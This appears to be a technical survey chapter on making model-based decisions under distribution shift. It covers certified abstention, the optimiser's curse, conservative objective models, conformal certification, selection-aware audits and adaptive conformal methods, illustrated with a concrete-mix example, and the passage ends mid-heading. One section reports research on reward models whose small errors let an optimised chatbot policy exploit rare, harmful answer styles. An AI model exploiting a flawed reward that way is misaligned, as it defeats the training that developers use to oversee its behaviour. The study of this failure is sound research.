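A method can keep the selective risk low by abstaining on almost every case, which is little use to someone who needs the model to do most of the work. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, therefore add a minimum answer rate β. Their method either certifies that the risk among answers is at most α and the answer rate at least β, or refuses to give a certificate:

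1. Before seeing the data, divide the inputs into cells and assume that the density ratio is constant within each cell. Estimate these ratios from one part of the data.
2. For each candidate threshold, use other labelled source data to check with high confidence that the risk is at most α, leaving a margin for errors in the ratios.
3. Use other unlabelled deployment inputs to check with high confidence that the answer rate is at least β.
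4. Among the thresholds that pass both checks, return the one with the highest guaranteed answer rate. If none passes, refuse.

Some requirements are impossible to meet. Suppose half of the builder's mixes have a 2% chance of being too weak and half have a 38% chance. To keep failures among accepted mixes at 10%, the builder can accept all the safer mixes but only 29% of the others, so the highest possible answer rate is 64%. If the builder requires an answer rate of 80%, no amount of data will help. The builder will have to find a better model, tolerate more failures or accept fewer mixes.

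Certification needs a lot of data when the required answer rate is achievable but close to the highest possible rate. Halving the gap between the two roughly quadruples the number of labelled and unlabelled examples needed.

A certificate may also be impossible because the developer knows too little about the shift. Liu and colleagues prove that if the developer knows only an upper limit on the density ratio, and that limit is 2 or more, no valid method can reliably certify every achievable case, however large the samples. The cells avoid this problem by restricting how the ratio can vary, but the certificate can be wrong if the ratio varies within a cell.

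In an audit of 1,024 simulated settings, the method issued certificates in 583 when given the exact ratios and in only eight when it had to estimate them. The audit found no violations in either group. A simpler rule that ignored estimation error produced statistically clear violations in 662 settings. On a real question-answering task that shifted from the SQuAD dataset to the news articles in NewsQA, the method issued no certificate. A later estimate of the highest possible answer rate was below the required rate.

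### What can follow abstention

The reason for abstaining should guide the choice of fallback. A person who sees the same inputs can't predict a very noisy outcome much better than the model can, but an engineer who knows how concrete hardens may do much better when the model lacks relevant source data. People can also supply labels for future training, but *Reliable prediction* warns that asking about the most ambiguous inputs may produce "weird" questions instead of informative ones. Choosing questions from realistic cases reduces this problem.

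A further measurement can settle the matter if the decision can wait. Suppose a test costs T and shows for certain whether the new mix reaches 35 MPa. The builder then uses the new mix if it passes and the proven mix if it fails, for an expected payoff of

10p − 2(1 − p) − T = 12p − 2 − T.

With T = 1, testing beats both mixes when p is between 0.08 and 0.98. With T = 8, it does so only when p is between 0.67 and 0.83, and with T above 9.6 it never does. T should include the cost of waiting 90 days.

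A simpler model is a good fallback only if it includes knowledge that the original model lacks, as the physical model behind the network controller did. A straight line fitted to the same 28 days of data is easier to understand than a neural network, but its prediction for day 90 is no better supported.

### Returning to the existing rule

The existing policy is often a natural fallback because its average results are already known. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) uses it this way in a study of pre-trial risk assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The county's scoring system gives arrested people points for factors such as a violent charge or earlier convictions. Four or more points trigger a warning to the judge of a raised risk of new violent crime.

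Everyone with at least four points gets this flag and no one else does, so the records cannot show directly what would happen if a person with five points went unflagged. The data came from an experiment with 1,891 cases, in which judges saw the assessment in 948 chosen at random.

Ben-Michael and colleagues assume limits on how much the effect of the system's advice can change from one score to the next. These limits give a range for each effect that the data don't show. The method then chooses the threshold with the best worst-case result across these ranges. The existing threshold is one of the options, so the method changes the rule only if the change looks beneficial even in the worst case. The guarantee that the new rule is no worse on average holds with 80% confidence here and depends on the assumed limits.

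When a violent crime was treated as 1 to 11 times as bad as an unnecessary flag, the method raised the threshold from four points to six, which removed 95% of the flags. From 11 times upwards, it kept the existing threshold. The switch at 11 implies a worst-case increase in violent crime of about 1/11, or nine percentage points, among people who would lose the flag. When the researchers changed the points for each factor instead of the threshold, the method returned to the existing system when a crime was treated as five times as bad as an unnecessary flag.

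They also tried attaching the cost to the judge's decision to require cash bail instead of to the flag. After allowing for statistical uncertainty, the method found no change it could justify. Keeping the old rule in these cases shows only that the data could not rule out harm from a change, not that the old rule is good.

### Reviewers, groups and unsafe fallbacks

Abstention can overload the people who receive the cases. Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases a week and its reviewers can take 100. If a shift raises the abstention rate from 5% to 40%, reviewers receive 400 cases a week and the backlog grows by 300. Raising the threshold for abstaining until only 100 cases remain would make the model handle cases it had just rejected. It would be safer to review the highest-stakes cases and give the others a default such as the proven mix, if one exists.

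The overall abstention rate can also hide large differences between groups. If a model abstains on 5% of cases in a group of 900 people and 40% in a group of 100, the overall rate is only 8.5%, but people in the smaller group are eight times as likely to face a delay. The gap may persist if the fallback produces no outcomes to learn from. Average results can hide harm too, and Ben-Michael and colleagues note that their guarantee does not protect each subgroup. Requiring safety for every group would be fairer but could limit how much the average result improves.

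A shift can make the fallback unsafe too. Reviewers may rely on experience that no longer applies, and an existing policy's good record may come from a different population. If the builder's cement supplier changes its product, the proven mix may also weaken. If that mix then had a 10% chance of falling short, with the same loss of 50, its expected payoff would drop from −2 to 0.9 × (−2) − 0.1 × 50 = −6.8. The builder should therefore test the proven mix with the new cement as well.

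## Choosing among options by the model's own scores

Suppose the builder has 100 candidate recipes and plans to use the one with the highest predicted strength at 90 days. The model's errors average zero across these recipes, with a standard deviation of 3 MPa, and the recipes come from the same population as the source data, so there is no distribution shift. The prediction for the chosen recipe will still usually be too high, because a recipe is more likely to rank first if the model overestimates its strength.

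For example, suppose two mixes will both reach 33 MPa, and each prediction is independently equally likely to be 3 MPa too high or 3 MPa too low. The higher prediction is 36 MPa unless both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 0.75 × 36 + 0.25 × 30 = 34.5 MPa. That is 1.5 MPa too high, although neither prediction is biased on its own.

### The optimiser's curse

For any set of options, the average of the highest prediction is at least as high as the highest average prediction:

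E[max f(x)] ≥ max E[f(x)].

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) also uses to derive the optimistic bias. It traces the name "optimizer's curse" to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler.

If all 100 mixes are equally strong and the errors are independent and normal, the largest error averages 2.5 standard deviations. The model then over-predicts the strength of the top-ranked mix by an average of 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 MPa. If every mix will reach only 33 MPa, the highest prediction is about 40.5 MPa, and the builder approves a mix that is too weak. The average over-prediction would be 4.6 MPa with 10 mixes and 11.6 MPa with 10,000.

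Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call this the selection tax and give bounds for it. They assume that the errors average zero and that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The errors may depend on one another. With N options,

average over-prediction of the winner ≤ σ · √(2 ln(N + 1)),

which is 9.1 MPa for the builder. A simpler but looser version, 2σ√(ln N), gives 12.9.

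No positive lower bound holds in every case, because a mix that is far better than the rest will win whatever the errors are. For equally good options with independent normal errors, however, the average is at least

(1 − 1/e) · σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This comes to 4.4 MPa here. Both bounds grow in proportion to √(ln N) when N is large, so the tax rises slowly but has no ceiling.

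Prediction intervals don't solve the problem. Suppose the builder computes an 80% lower bound for each of the 100 equally strong mixes by subtracting the same margin from each prediction. Because the mixes are equally strong, the one with the highest bound has the largest over-prediction, so its bound holds only if all 100 do. If the errors are independent, the probability of that is 0.8¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. With 99% bounds, it is still only 37%.

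Real mixes differ in strength, which reduces how much the winning prediction overestimates the chosen mix. If true strengths have a standard deviation of 4 MPa and prediction errors have one of 3 MPa, the predictions have a standard deviation of 5 MPa. The winning prediction is then about 12.5 MPa above the average mix, but the chosen mix's true strength is only 8 MPa above average. The strongest of the 100 mixes is 10 MPa above average, so the builder's regret is 2 MPa. The winning prediction is 4.5 MPa above the chosen mix's true strength and 2.5 MPa above the best mix's true strength. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), the literature uses both gaps as definitions of the "winner's curse".

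In this example, the builder can correct the estimate by keeping 4²/(4² + 3²) = 64% of each prediction's distance from the average, which turns 12.5 into 8. The correction doesn't change the ranking if all predictions are equally noisy; otherwise, it pulls the noisier ones further toward the average. To use it, the builder must know how large the errors are among the options that might win, and can't learn this from source data once the search leaves the source region.

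The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review with several examples. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Bidders in groups of six or seven lost money, while those in groups of three or four made some profit, as expected if the curse grows with the number of competitors.

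### High accuracy and the worst choice

A more accurate model has a smaller σ, so it might seem that a good enough R² would make selection safe. Ma and Zhao prove that no R² below 1 is enough. In a version of their example with concrete, half of 10,000 mixes reach 40 MPa and half reach 20. The model is exactly right about all of them except one weak mix, which it predicts at 42 MPa. That single error of 22 MPa gives

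R² = 1 − 22² / (10,000 × 10²) = 0.9995,

but the builder picks that mix and gets 20 MPa, the worst available. A bad R² can also go with a perfect choice. A model that triples every strength has a terrible R² and still ranks the mixes correctly.

The quality of a model's choices depends on how it ranks the options. Ma and Zhao show that a model's choices are within ε of the best on every possible list of options if and only if the model never reverses the order of two options whose true values differ by more than ε. A developer can't check this condition from average errors.

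Misspecification can cause the same failure without any noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is accurate and calibrated, the historical treatments were random, and the treatment is chosen on one half of the data and its effect estimated on the other. In one version of the example, the estimated outcome of the chosen treatment is 75% of the best achievable, but its true outcome is zero. Splitting the data removes the bias from chance errors, but both halves lead to the same wrong model, and the search for the best treatment selects the one for which that model is most wrong.

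### Error-regret mismatch in learned rewards

In reinforcement learning, the options are policies, which are rules for choosing an action in every state. Developers often train a reward model on data and then search for the policy with the highest predicted reward. Fluri, Lang and colleagues use the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a reward model has low error on its training distribution but leads to a policy with large regret (*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, 2025). They scale regret so that the best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1.

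A low error does guarantee something. Lukas Fluri (2025) explains in a summary of the paper that if every state-action pair has some probability in the training data, a small enough error keeps the regret below any chosen limit L. It is sufficient that the average error, as a share of the reward's range, is below

(1 − γ)/√2 · (range of J / range of R) · (probability of the rarest pair) · L.

Here R is the true reward, J is a policy's total discounted reward, and γ is the discount factor. The product of the factors before the last two is at most 0.71. With a million state-action pairs, the rarest has a probability of at most one in a million, so limiting regret to 0.1 this way requires an average error below 0.00000007 of the reward's range. The bound is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof could not relax it much.

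If the error ε is fixed in advance, the guarantee fails for many training distributions. Suppose a bad policy visits only pairs whose combined share of the training data is below ε. A reward model can then give those pairs the highest reward, be right everywhere else, and still have a low average error. The builder faces a one-step version of this problem. If an unusual type of recipe makes up 0.5% of the source data, over-predicting its strength by 20 MPa adds only 0.1 MPa to the average absolute error, but a search for the strongest mix will select that type.

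Better data collection can't always help. If at least 1/ε bad policies have no state-action pairs in common, every training distribution puts a probability of at most ε on the state-action pairs of at least one of them. Fluri's example is a chatbot that could give a harmful answer in very many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. Some style will always be rare in the training data, and the reward model may score it too highly.

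Developers usually regularise the policy by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a trusted reference policy. If the reward error is small enough, the resulting policy is guaranteed to have less regret than the reference policy, unless the reference was already the best choice under the penalised true reward. For a fixed error, failure is still possible but harder, because the pairs that the worst policy visits must be rarer in the training data than without the penalty, by a factor that depends partly on the penalty's size.

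Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots on human preferences. In this setting the reference policy also generates the reward model's training data, so bad answers it rarely gives are rare in that data too. All these negative results are worst-case results. They show that a harmful reward model can pass the error test, but not that training is likely to produce one. Fluri and colleagues note that deep learning often does better than its worst case.

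Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion for designs chosen from a fixed dataset. They review proofs that some functions are easy to learn to a low average error, and easy to minimise once known, but impossible to minimise well from a reasonable number of samples. Their own positive results require accuracy only along the optimiser's path. For a convex function, suppose the learned gradient is off by at most ζ at every step. After T steps, the average of the points visited is within

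(G + ζ)·D/√T + ζ·D

of the minimum, where G limits the true gradient and D is the width of the search region. More steps shrink the first term but not the second. The path depends on the learned model, so the developer doesn't know in advance where the model will have to be accurate.

### Conservative Objective Models

One remedy is to train the model to give low scores to the designs that an optimiser would otherwise exploit. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, do this in a loop:

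1. Start from designs in the training data and change each one in 50 small steps, always in the direction that raises the model's current prediction.
2. Update the model to reduce α · (average prediction for the altered designs − average prediction for the training designs) + ½ · (average squared error on the training designs).
3. Repeat both steps until training ends.
4. Start from the best training design and take the same number of uphill steps to find the final design.

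If the model could set each prediction independently, the loss in step 2 would be lowest at

f(x) = μ(x) − α · (r(x) − 1),

where μ(x) is the conditional mean and r(x) is how many times more common x is among the altered designs than in the training data. With α = 2, the prediction for a design with r = 3 would be 4 MPa below the mean, and for one with r = 0.5 it would be 1 MPa above. The scores are therefore suitable for choosing a design but not for judging whether it will reach 35 MPa. That requires a separate calibration.

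Trabucco and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the average prediction for the designs the search finds is no higher than their average true value. The proof assumes that the network is very wide and that there is a limit to how fast the true function can change. Because the result is about an average, a single design can still be worse than predicted. A very large α keeps the search close to the training data, so it misses possible improvements.

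The original tests covered seven design tasks, including robot bodies, proteins and superconductors. Each method proposed 128 designs and was scored by the true value of the best one. Conservative models had a normalised average of 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the next-best method, which used gradient ascent on the average prediction of an ensemble. On one robot task, gradient ascent on an ordinary model's predictions scored 0.293, below the 0.565 of the best design in the training data. The conservative model did slightly worse than the ordinary one at finding DNA sequences that bind to a protein, scoring 0.945 against 0.977. Scoring only the best of 128 designs doesn't show how many of the others were bad, which matters to a builder who will use just one.

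Later papers report better results. *Data-Driven Offline Decision-Making via Invariant Representation Learning* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2022) trains the network so that optimised designs and training designs have similar internal features. The network's predictions for designs far from the data are then close to the training average, much like the drift described earlier for image networks, so those designs no longer look attractive. Qi and colleagues report that their method outperformed the best earlier ones. Qian and colleagues' method, which learns from sequences of improving designs, had the best average rank, 3.1, among 25 methods on five tasks.

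These rankings may exaggerate progress on some tasks. On the DNA task, a leading method from 2026 scored 0.988, but Trabucco and colleagues' ordinary ensemble had already scored 0.986 in 2021.

### Penalties for uncertainty and distance

A simpler approach is to subtract a multiple of the model's uncertainty from each score. Suppose one mix has a predicted strength of 46 MPa with a standard deviation of 5, and another has 43 with a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 41 and 42, so the builder picks the second. This works only if the uncertainty is larger where the errors are larger, which can fail in an ensemble because its members can share an error and so agree on a wrong prediction. In Trabucco and colleagues' tests, using the lowest prediction in an ensemble gave a normalised average of 0.829, which was better than a single model's 0.750 but slightly worse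 than using the ensemble's mean.

A distance limit instead excludes designs that are too far from the training data. Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025) combined such a limit with conformal intervals in *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*. They split 150,000 simulated cases into training, calibration and test sets, and used the trained ensemble to search 16,384 wing shapes. A shape stayed in the search only if it was close enough to its 20 nearest training designs and its intervals met the lift requirement at three speeds. They then chose 20 wings and ran new simulations of each at all three speeds. The joint 95% intervals covered 58 of the 60 cases, and all 60 met the design's hard constraints.

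This is good evidence because Lipaei and colleagues simulated the designs after the search had chosen them. But the conditions were favourable, because data were plentiful and the same deterministic simulator provided the true values for both training and testing. A few hundred concrete specimens would leave much larger gaps between neighbours, and a distance limit strict enough to be safe might exclude every promising recipe.

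### Ranking losses

If only the order of the options matters, a developer can train the model on the order directly. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, take pairs of designs, mostly with one from the best 20% of the data and one from the rest. For a better design x₁ and a worse design x₂, the loss is

max(0, β − (h(x₁) − h(x₂))).

The loss is zero once the better design's score h exceeds the worse design's by at least β, so the model gains nothing from fitting exact values. On five benchmark tasks, this method had the best average rank, 1.6, among seven methods published since 2024. That comparison did not include Conservative Objective Models.

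Lyu and colleagues argue that ranking has a theoretical advantage over squared error, but they compare upper bounds on the two errors, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error in practice. Their bound for ranking also grows with the distance between the good designs and the training data. If the best recipes look nothing like the tested ones, a ranking model has to extrapolate too. Its scores have no units, so the builder would still need another model to estimate whether the top-ranked mix reaches 35 MPa.

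### Lookahead regularisation

Sometimes people use a model to decide how to change something they already have. A patient who sees that a risk calculator gives wine drinkers a lower risk of heart attack may start drinking wine, although the data show only a correlation. Rosenfeld, Hilgard and colleagues, in *From Predictions to Decisions* (2020), train the model with such reactions in mind. They assume that each user moves from x to a new input x′ by taking a step in the direction that most increases the prediction, changing only the features that can change. The training loss is

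Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ · Σ max(0, yᵢ − lᵢ′),

where lᵢ′ is the lower end of an interval for the outcome at x′. If a mix now reaches 38 MPa and the interval for the altered recipe is 36 to 44 MPa, the penalty is 2λ. If the lower end is 38 or more, there is no penalty. Among models that fit the data about equally well, training therefore favours one whose advice leads to reliable improvements.

A separate model supplies the intervals, because f could otherwise avoid the penalty by predicting high values at x′, where few data constrain it. Rosenfeld and colleagues train the interval model with density ratios as weights, since the altered inputs have a different distribution. They retrain f, the interval model and the classifier that estimates the weights in turn, because the ratios change whenever f changes.

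The method requires a correct description of how users react. It also assumes that there are no hidden causes, so that changing an input has the effect the data suggest. If that assumption fails, the interval for the wine drinker could be narrow but wrong.

### Certifying candidates after the search

Instead of changing the model, a developer can let the search be as aggressive as it likes and then check each candidate. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization*, gives every candidate a lower bound by weighted conformal prediction and accepts those whose bound reaches a target. What is new is the source of the weights. If the search favours high scores but pays a price for leaving the source distribution, the distribution of its candidates has the density ratio

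w(x) ∝ exp(f(x)/T).

The temperature T sets how strongly the search favours high scores. With T = 2 MPa, a recipe whose prediction is 4 MPa higher than another's gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight. The weights come from the same model that causes the shift, so no classifier is needed to estimate them.

Choi tested the method on a synthetic function with one input, using a model that greatly over-predicts in part of the candidate region. Each of the 40 runs used 300 candidates and a nominal coverage of 90%.

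| Rule for accepting a candidate | Share accepted | Coverage of the lower bound | Accepted candidates below the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction reaches the target | 100% | – | 59% |
| Unweighted conformal bound reaches it | 50% | 0.416 | 22.7% |
| Weighted bound reaches it (Choi's method) | 16.7% | 0.990 | 0.4% |

The method is very sensitive to the coverage demanded. At a nominal 95%, it accepted only 0.3% of the candidates.

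The result does not certify extrapolation beyond the calibration data, because the theorem requires a finite density ratio, which means the calibration data must overlap with the candidates. The candidates lay between 1.55 and 3, outside the training range of −1.5 to 1.5. Choi does not state where the calibration inputs lay, but the test's formulas suggest that some were in the candidate region. The conformal score is the over-prediction divided by the model's stated uncertainty. Without noise, it never exceeds about 1 inside the training range, but it is about 3 near x = 2.58, where the model over-predicts most. Calibration scores of up to 1 could not have produced bounds low enough to cover the candidates there.

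The experiment is therefore better evidence for reweighting calibration data that overlap with the candidates than for certifying designs beyond all measurements.

Choi also used the true temperature because estimating it from the validation data made most of the bounds useless. The guarantee covers one new candidate drawn from the search's distribution, not the accepted candidates as a group or the highest-scoring one. Controlling errors among the accepted candidates requires a selection procedure such as those in the previous section.

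### Auditing the options that win

The most direct check is to measure the options the model selects. Ma and Zhao describe a materials project that used machine learning to screen millions of candidate crystals. An automated laboratory guided by its rankings reported dozens of new compounds, but experts who later re-examined the top picks concluded that most were misidentified or already known. Their re-examination, rather than a better accuracy score, revealed the errors.

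Checking a random sample of options can miss the problem. If the model badly over-predicts a share p of all options, the winner among N options is one of them with a probability of up to

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each option independently fails with probability p = 1%, the chance that at least one of N = 100 options fails is 63%. To guarantee that at most 1% of winners fail, a random audit would have to show that p is below about 0.01%, which takes on the order of 10,000 measurements.

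Ma and Zhao's selection-aware audit copies the way the model will work in use:

1. Draw a fresh set of N options.
2. Let the model choose its favourite.
3. Measure that one option and record whether it fails.
4. Repeat, and compute an upper limit on the failure rate.

It takes about 300 rounds without a failure to be 95% confident that at most 1% of winners fail. The builder can tolerate a failure rate of 20%, so 14 rounds would be enough. If the winners from 14 separate sets of 100 recipes all reached 35 MPa, the builder could be 95% confident that fewer than 20% of future winners would fall short. The tests could run at the same time, so they would take 90 days in total.

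An audit makes sense only for repeated decisions. Ma and Zhao prove that verifying a single comparison takes about as much work as settling it by direct measurement, so a builder who needs just one mix should test that mix. When they searched for good neural-network designs, they needed 25 times fewer measurements per certified design with an audited model than with random draws. Including training and auditing, the saving was 14-fold for 100 designs, and the method broke even at about four designs. A better search that relied only on measurements would narrow the gap.

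They also tested whether audits predict how well a model will choose. They used three tasks in which the right answer was known for every option. Two involved choosing settings for a learning algorithm, and the third was the neural-network task, with 15,625 designs. For each of 432 trained models, they estimated how often a fresh random option was clearly better than the winner of a separate set, which takes two measurements per round. They compared this rate with the model's regret when it chose from 100 options.

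| Measure | Rank correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| Audit with a large measurement budget | 0.89–0.99 |
| Audit with 120 rounds | 0.80–0.94 |
| R² | 0.33–0.80 |

The first row is less impressive than it looks because an audit with enough rounds nearly repeats the deployment. The second row is more useful, since some laboratories could realistically run 120 rounds. R² performed worst on the neural-network task, with correlations of 0.33 and 0.38.

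The selection tax also varied widely between models in the experiments. Two linear models, trained the same way on the same task, over-predicted 24.7% and 25.2% of random options by more than the tolerance. When they chose from 1,000 options, the first never failed and the second always did. Random forests often had high error rates on random options but became safer as the number of options grew, because their errors were not among their top scores. An audit result for one trained model therefore doesn't apply to others of the same type.

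Ma and Zhao used split conformal prediction with 120 randomly chosen measurements to compute a lower bound meant to fail at most 20% of the time. The bound held for random options, but it failed in up to 99% of cases for options chosen by the model's scores. An audit that used 120 measurements of such chosen options gave a bound that failed in at most 15% of cases.

Putting a lower bound on the winner's value took about 250 measurements. Guaranteeing that the winner is close to the best of 100 options at least 90% of the time took 5,990 for the audit alone, even with no failures. The lower bound is enough for the builder, because the payoff depends on reaching 35 MPa and not on finding the strongest mix.

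None of these checks must count predictions as measurements. In a two-option example from Ma and Zhao, the model ranks the worse option higher, and the developer keeps adding its predictions to the data as if they were test results. The intervals shrink around the predictions until the worse option looks certain to be better, without any real measurements.

If a model fails its audit, measuring the options it rates highest also repairs it with the fewest measurements. In simulations with artificial errors, correcting the highest predictions first restored the guarantee after 50 to 530 measurements, while correcting randomly chosen predictions had not restored it after 6,400. When training a model from scratch, however, measuring only the options it currently rated highest took three times as many labels as sampling evenly, because it left competing regions unexplored.

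An audit is no longer valid once the developer retrains the model or the options start to come from a different source. It also applies only to searches over the same number of options. If the builder audits winners from sets of 100 recipes and then searches 10,000, the average over-prediction in the equal-strength example rises from 7.5 to 11.6 MPa, and the audit's limit on the failure rate no longer holds.

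## Adjusting caution as outcomes arrive

A builder who keeps making new mixes can learn from the strengths of earlier ones. If too many recent strengths fell below their predicted lower bounds, the builder can lower the next bounds without knowing whether the cause was the cement, the weather or the model. Online methods make this adjustment after every outcome. They need no density ratio, and they can respond to conditional shift, which weighting by inputs cannot correct.

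### Adaptive conformal inference

Split conformal prediction always uses the same quantile of the calibration errors. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the quantile move. Their method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), replaces the fixed miss rate α with a level α(t) and updates it after each outcome:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ · (α − miss(t)).

Here α is still the target miss rate, miss(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside its interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. The interval at time t uses the 1 − α(t) quantile of recent errors.

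With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises α(t) by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss. Suppose the builder learns each strength before choosing the next mix, every prediction is 41 MPa, and the recent errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 4 MPa.

| Outcomes so far | α(t) | Allowance for over-prediction (MPa) | Lower bound (MPa) |
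|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 5.1 | 35.9 |
| One miss | 0.055 | 6.4 | 34.6 |
| Two misses in a row | 0.010 | 9.3 | 31.7 |
| Three misses in a row | −0.035 | Infinite | None |

One miss lowers the bound below the required 35 MPa, so the builder switches to the proven mix. Three hits would then raise α(t) to 0.07 and the bound to 35.1 MPa.

### Why long-run coverage holds

Adding up the first T updates and rearranging gives

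share of misses − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT).

The right-hand side shrinks as T grows because α(t) always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each step is smaller than γ, and α(t) moves back whenever it leaves the range from 0 to 1. When it is below 0, the interval is infinite, so the next outcome must be a hit and α(t) rises. When it is above 1, the interval is empty, so the next outcome must be a miss and α(t) falls.

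Starting from α(1) = 0.1, the share of misses is therefore within 0.95/(0.05T) = 19/T of the 10% target. After 1,000 outcomes, that is 1.9 percentage points. The limit on excess misses is tighter because α(t) can fall at most 0.15 below its starting value, so the number of misses can never exceed 10% of the outcomes by more than three. The proof assumes nothing about the data or the model, so it covers covariate shift, conditional shift and extrapolation.

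The guarantee depends on the infinite intervals. A builder who wanted a finite bound for every mix might stop α(t) from falling below 0.01, but Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback*, point out that such limits discard the record of misses the update has not yet made up for. With this limit, if new cement made every mix 12 MPa weaker and the builder kept the old calibration errors, about three-quarters of the bounds would fail, and α(t) would stay close to 0.01.

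### The next decision, and the weeks after a jump

A rule that repeatedly gave nine infinite intervals and then an empty one would have exactly 90% coverage in the long run, but it would be useless for decisions. The long-run guarantee therefore doesn't limit the chance that the next bound fails, and α(t) is not an estimate of that chance.

It also allows misses to cluster after a sudden change. If the intervals have been too wide for some time, α(t) may have risen to 0.4. There could then be nine misses in a row before the interval became infinite, since 0.4 − 9 × 0.045 is just below zero. Nine weak mixes in a row could ruin the builder, even though nine misses hardly affect the average over 1,000 outcomes.

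El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, measured how long coverage took to recover after shifts in simulated regression errors. When the average error jumped by four standard deviations, coverage over the latest 100 outcomes fell below 89% and took 102 steps to recover. For most other jumps and delays, recovery took between 100 and 200 steps. Part of this time comes from the measure itself, because each miss counts toward coverage for 100 steps.

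On real data, Gibbs and Candès compared ACI with a method that kept α(t) fixed at 0.1. In one test, they predicted the daily volatility of stocks. The fixed method failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, while ACI's coverage varied no more than it would if each outcome independently had a 10% chance of a miss. In the other test, they predicted Joe Biden's 2020 vote in about 3,000 US counties, ordered by time zone. The fixed method's coverage dropped when the time zone changed, while ACI's stayed near 90%. They averaged coverage over 500 trading days or 300 counties, so short runs of misses might not show up in these results.

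A decision rule that accounts for outcomes outside the prediction set needs the probability of such an outcome at each decision. Wang, Zhou and Dobriban (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*, add a second correction that uses past outcomes to adjust the predicted value of this probability. On all four forecasting tasks they tested, their method had a lower average loss than choosing a robust action from the sets produced by adaptive conformal inference (ACI). In a typical problem of this kind, a firm decides whether to cut its electricity use before a possible price spike. The outcomes in the four tasks were classes rather than continuous quantities.

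### Conformal Decision Theory

ACI widens the interval after every miss, including misses that would not have changed the decision. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, leave out the interval and adjust the decision rule directly. A single number λ sets how bold the rule is, and after each decision

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η · (ε − loss(t)),

where η is the step size, ε is the target for the average loss, and each loss lies between 0 and 1.

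The guarantee requires a setting that is safe enough. There must be a value λ_safe and a number of steps K such that, if λ stays at or below λ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε, whatever the data. K can be more than 1 because a robot, for example, may need several steps to move out of the way. If λ does not start far below λ_safe, then from step K onwards

average loss up to time t ≤ ε + ((λ(1) − λ_safe)/η + K) / t.

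The proof sums the updates as before. λ can't fall more than Kη below λ_safe, because by then the rule has been cautious long enough to reduce the loss.

Suppose the builder accepts a new mix if its predicted strength exceeds 35 MPa by more than a safety margin of −λ. The loss is 1 if an accepted mix is too weak and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.05 and η = 1 MPa, each failure widens the margin by 0.95 MPa, and every other decision narrows it by 0.05 MPa. If no prediction exceeds 50 MPa, the builder always uses the proven mix at a margin of 15 MPa, so that margin is safe with K = 1. Starting from a margin of 5 MPa, the builder will have at most 0.05t + 11 failures after t decisions, or 61 after 1,000.

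As with average coverage, failures can still cluster among the accepted mixes. The proven mix must also stay reliable, because if it fails more than 5% of the time, no margin can meet a 5% failure target.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a crowded plaza, using recorded movements of real pedestrians. The robot planned its path from predictions of where people would walk. It increased the penalty for being near pedestrians when the nearest one was closer than 2 metres, and reduced it otherwise. The ACI planner instead built prediction sets for the pedestrians' positions and tried to keep the robot out of those sets.

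| Planner | Step size | Time to goal (s) | Closest approach (m) | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | – | 8.6 | 0.16 | Yes |
| ACI | 0 to 0.1 | 24.7–27.2 | 0.08–0.80 | Yes |
| Conformal Decision Theory | 50 | 20.0 | 0.61 | Yes |
| Conformal Decision Theory | 100 | 17.4 | 1.14 | No |
| Conformal Decision Theory | 500 | 17.3 | 1.12 | No |
| Conformal Decision Theory | 1,000 | 16.2 | 1.27 | No |
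| Fixed high penalty | – | Never arrived | 2.27 | No |

ACI widened its prediction sets after wrong predictions about people who were far from the robot's path. Sometimes this left the robot no route, so it fell back on standing still, which worked poorly in a crowd because people walked into it.

The test covers one scene with one start and one goal, and the theorem limits the average loss, not collisions. In a second simulation, a robot picked items from a conveyor belt and adjusted the belt's speed to keep failed grasps at 5%. Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps, the average failure rate stayed within the target, and the robot picked about as many items as it would have at the best fixed speed for that target. Conditions did not change during the runs, so this simulation does not test adaptation to a shift.

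### Choosing the step size

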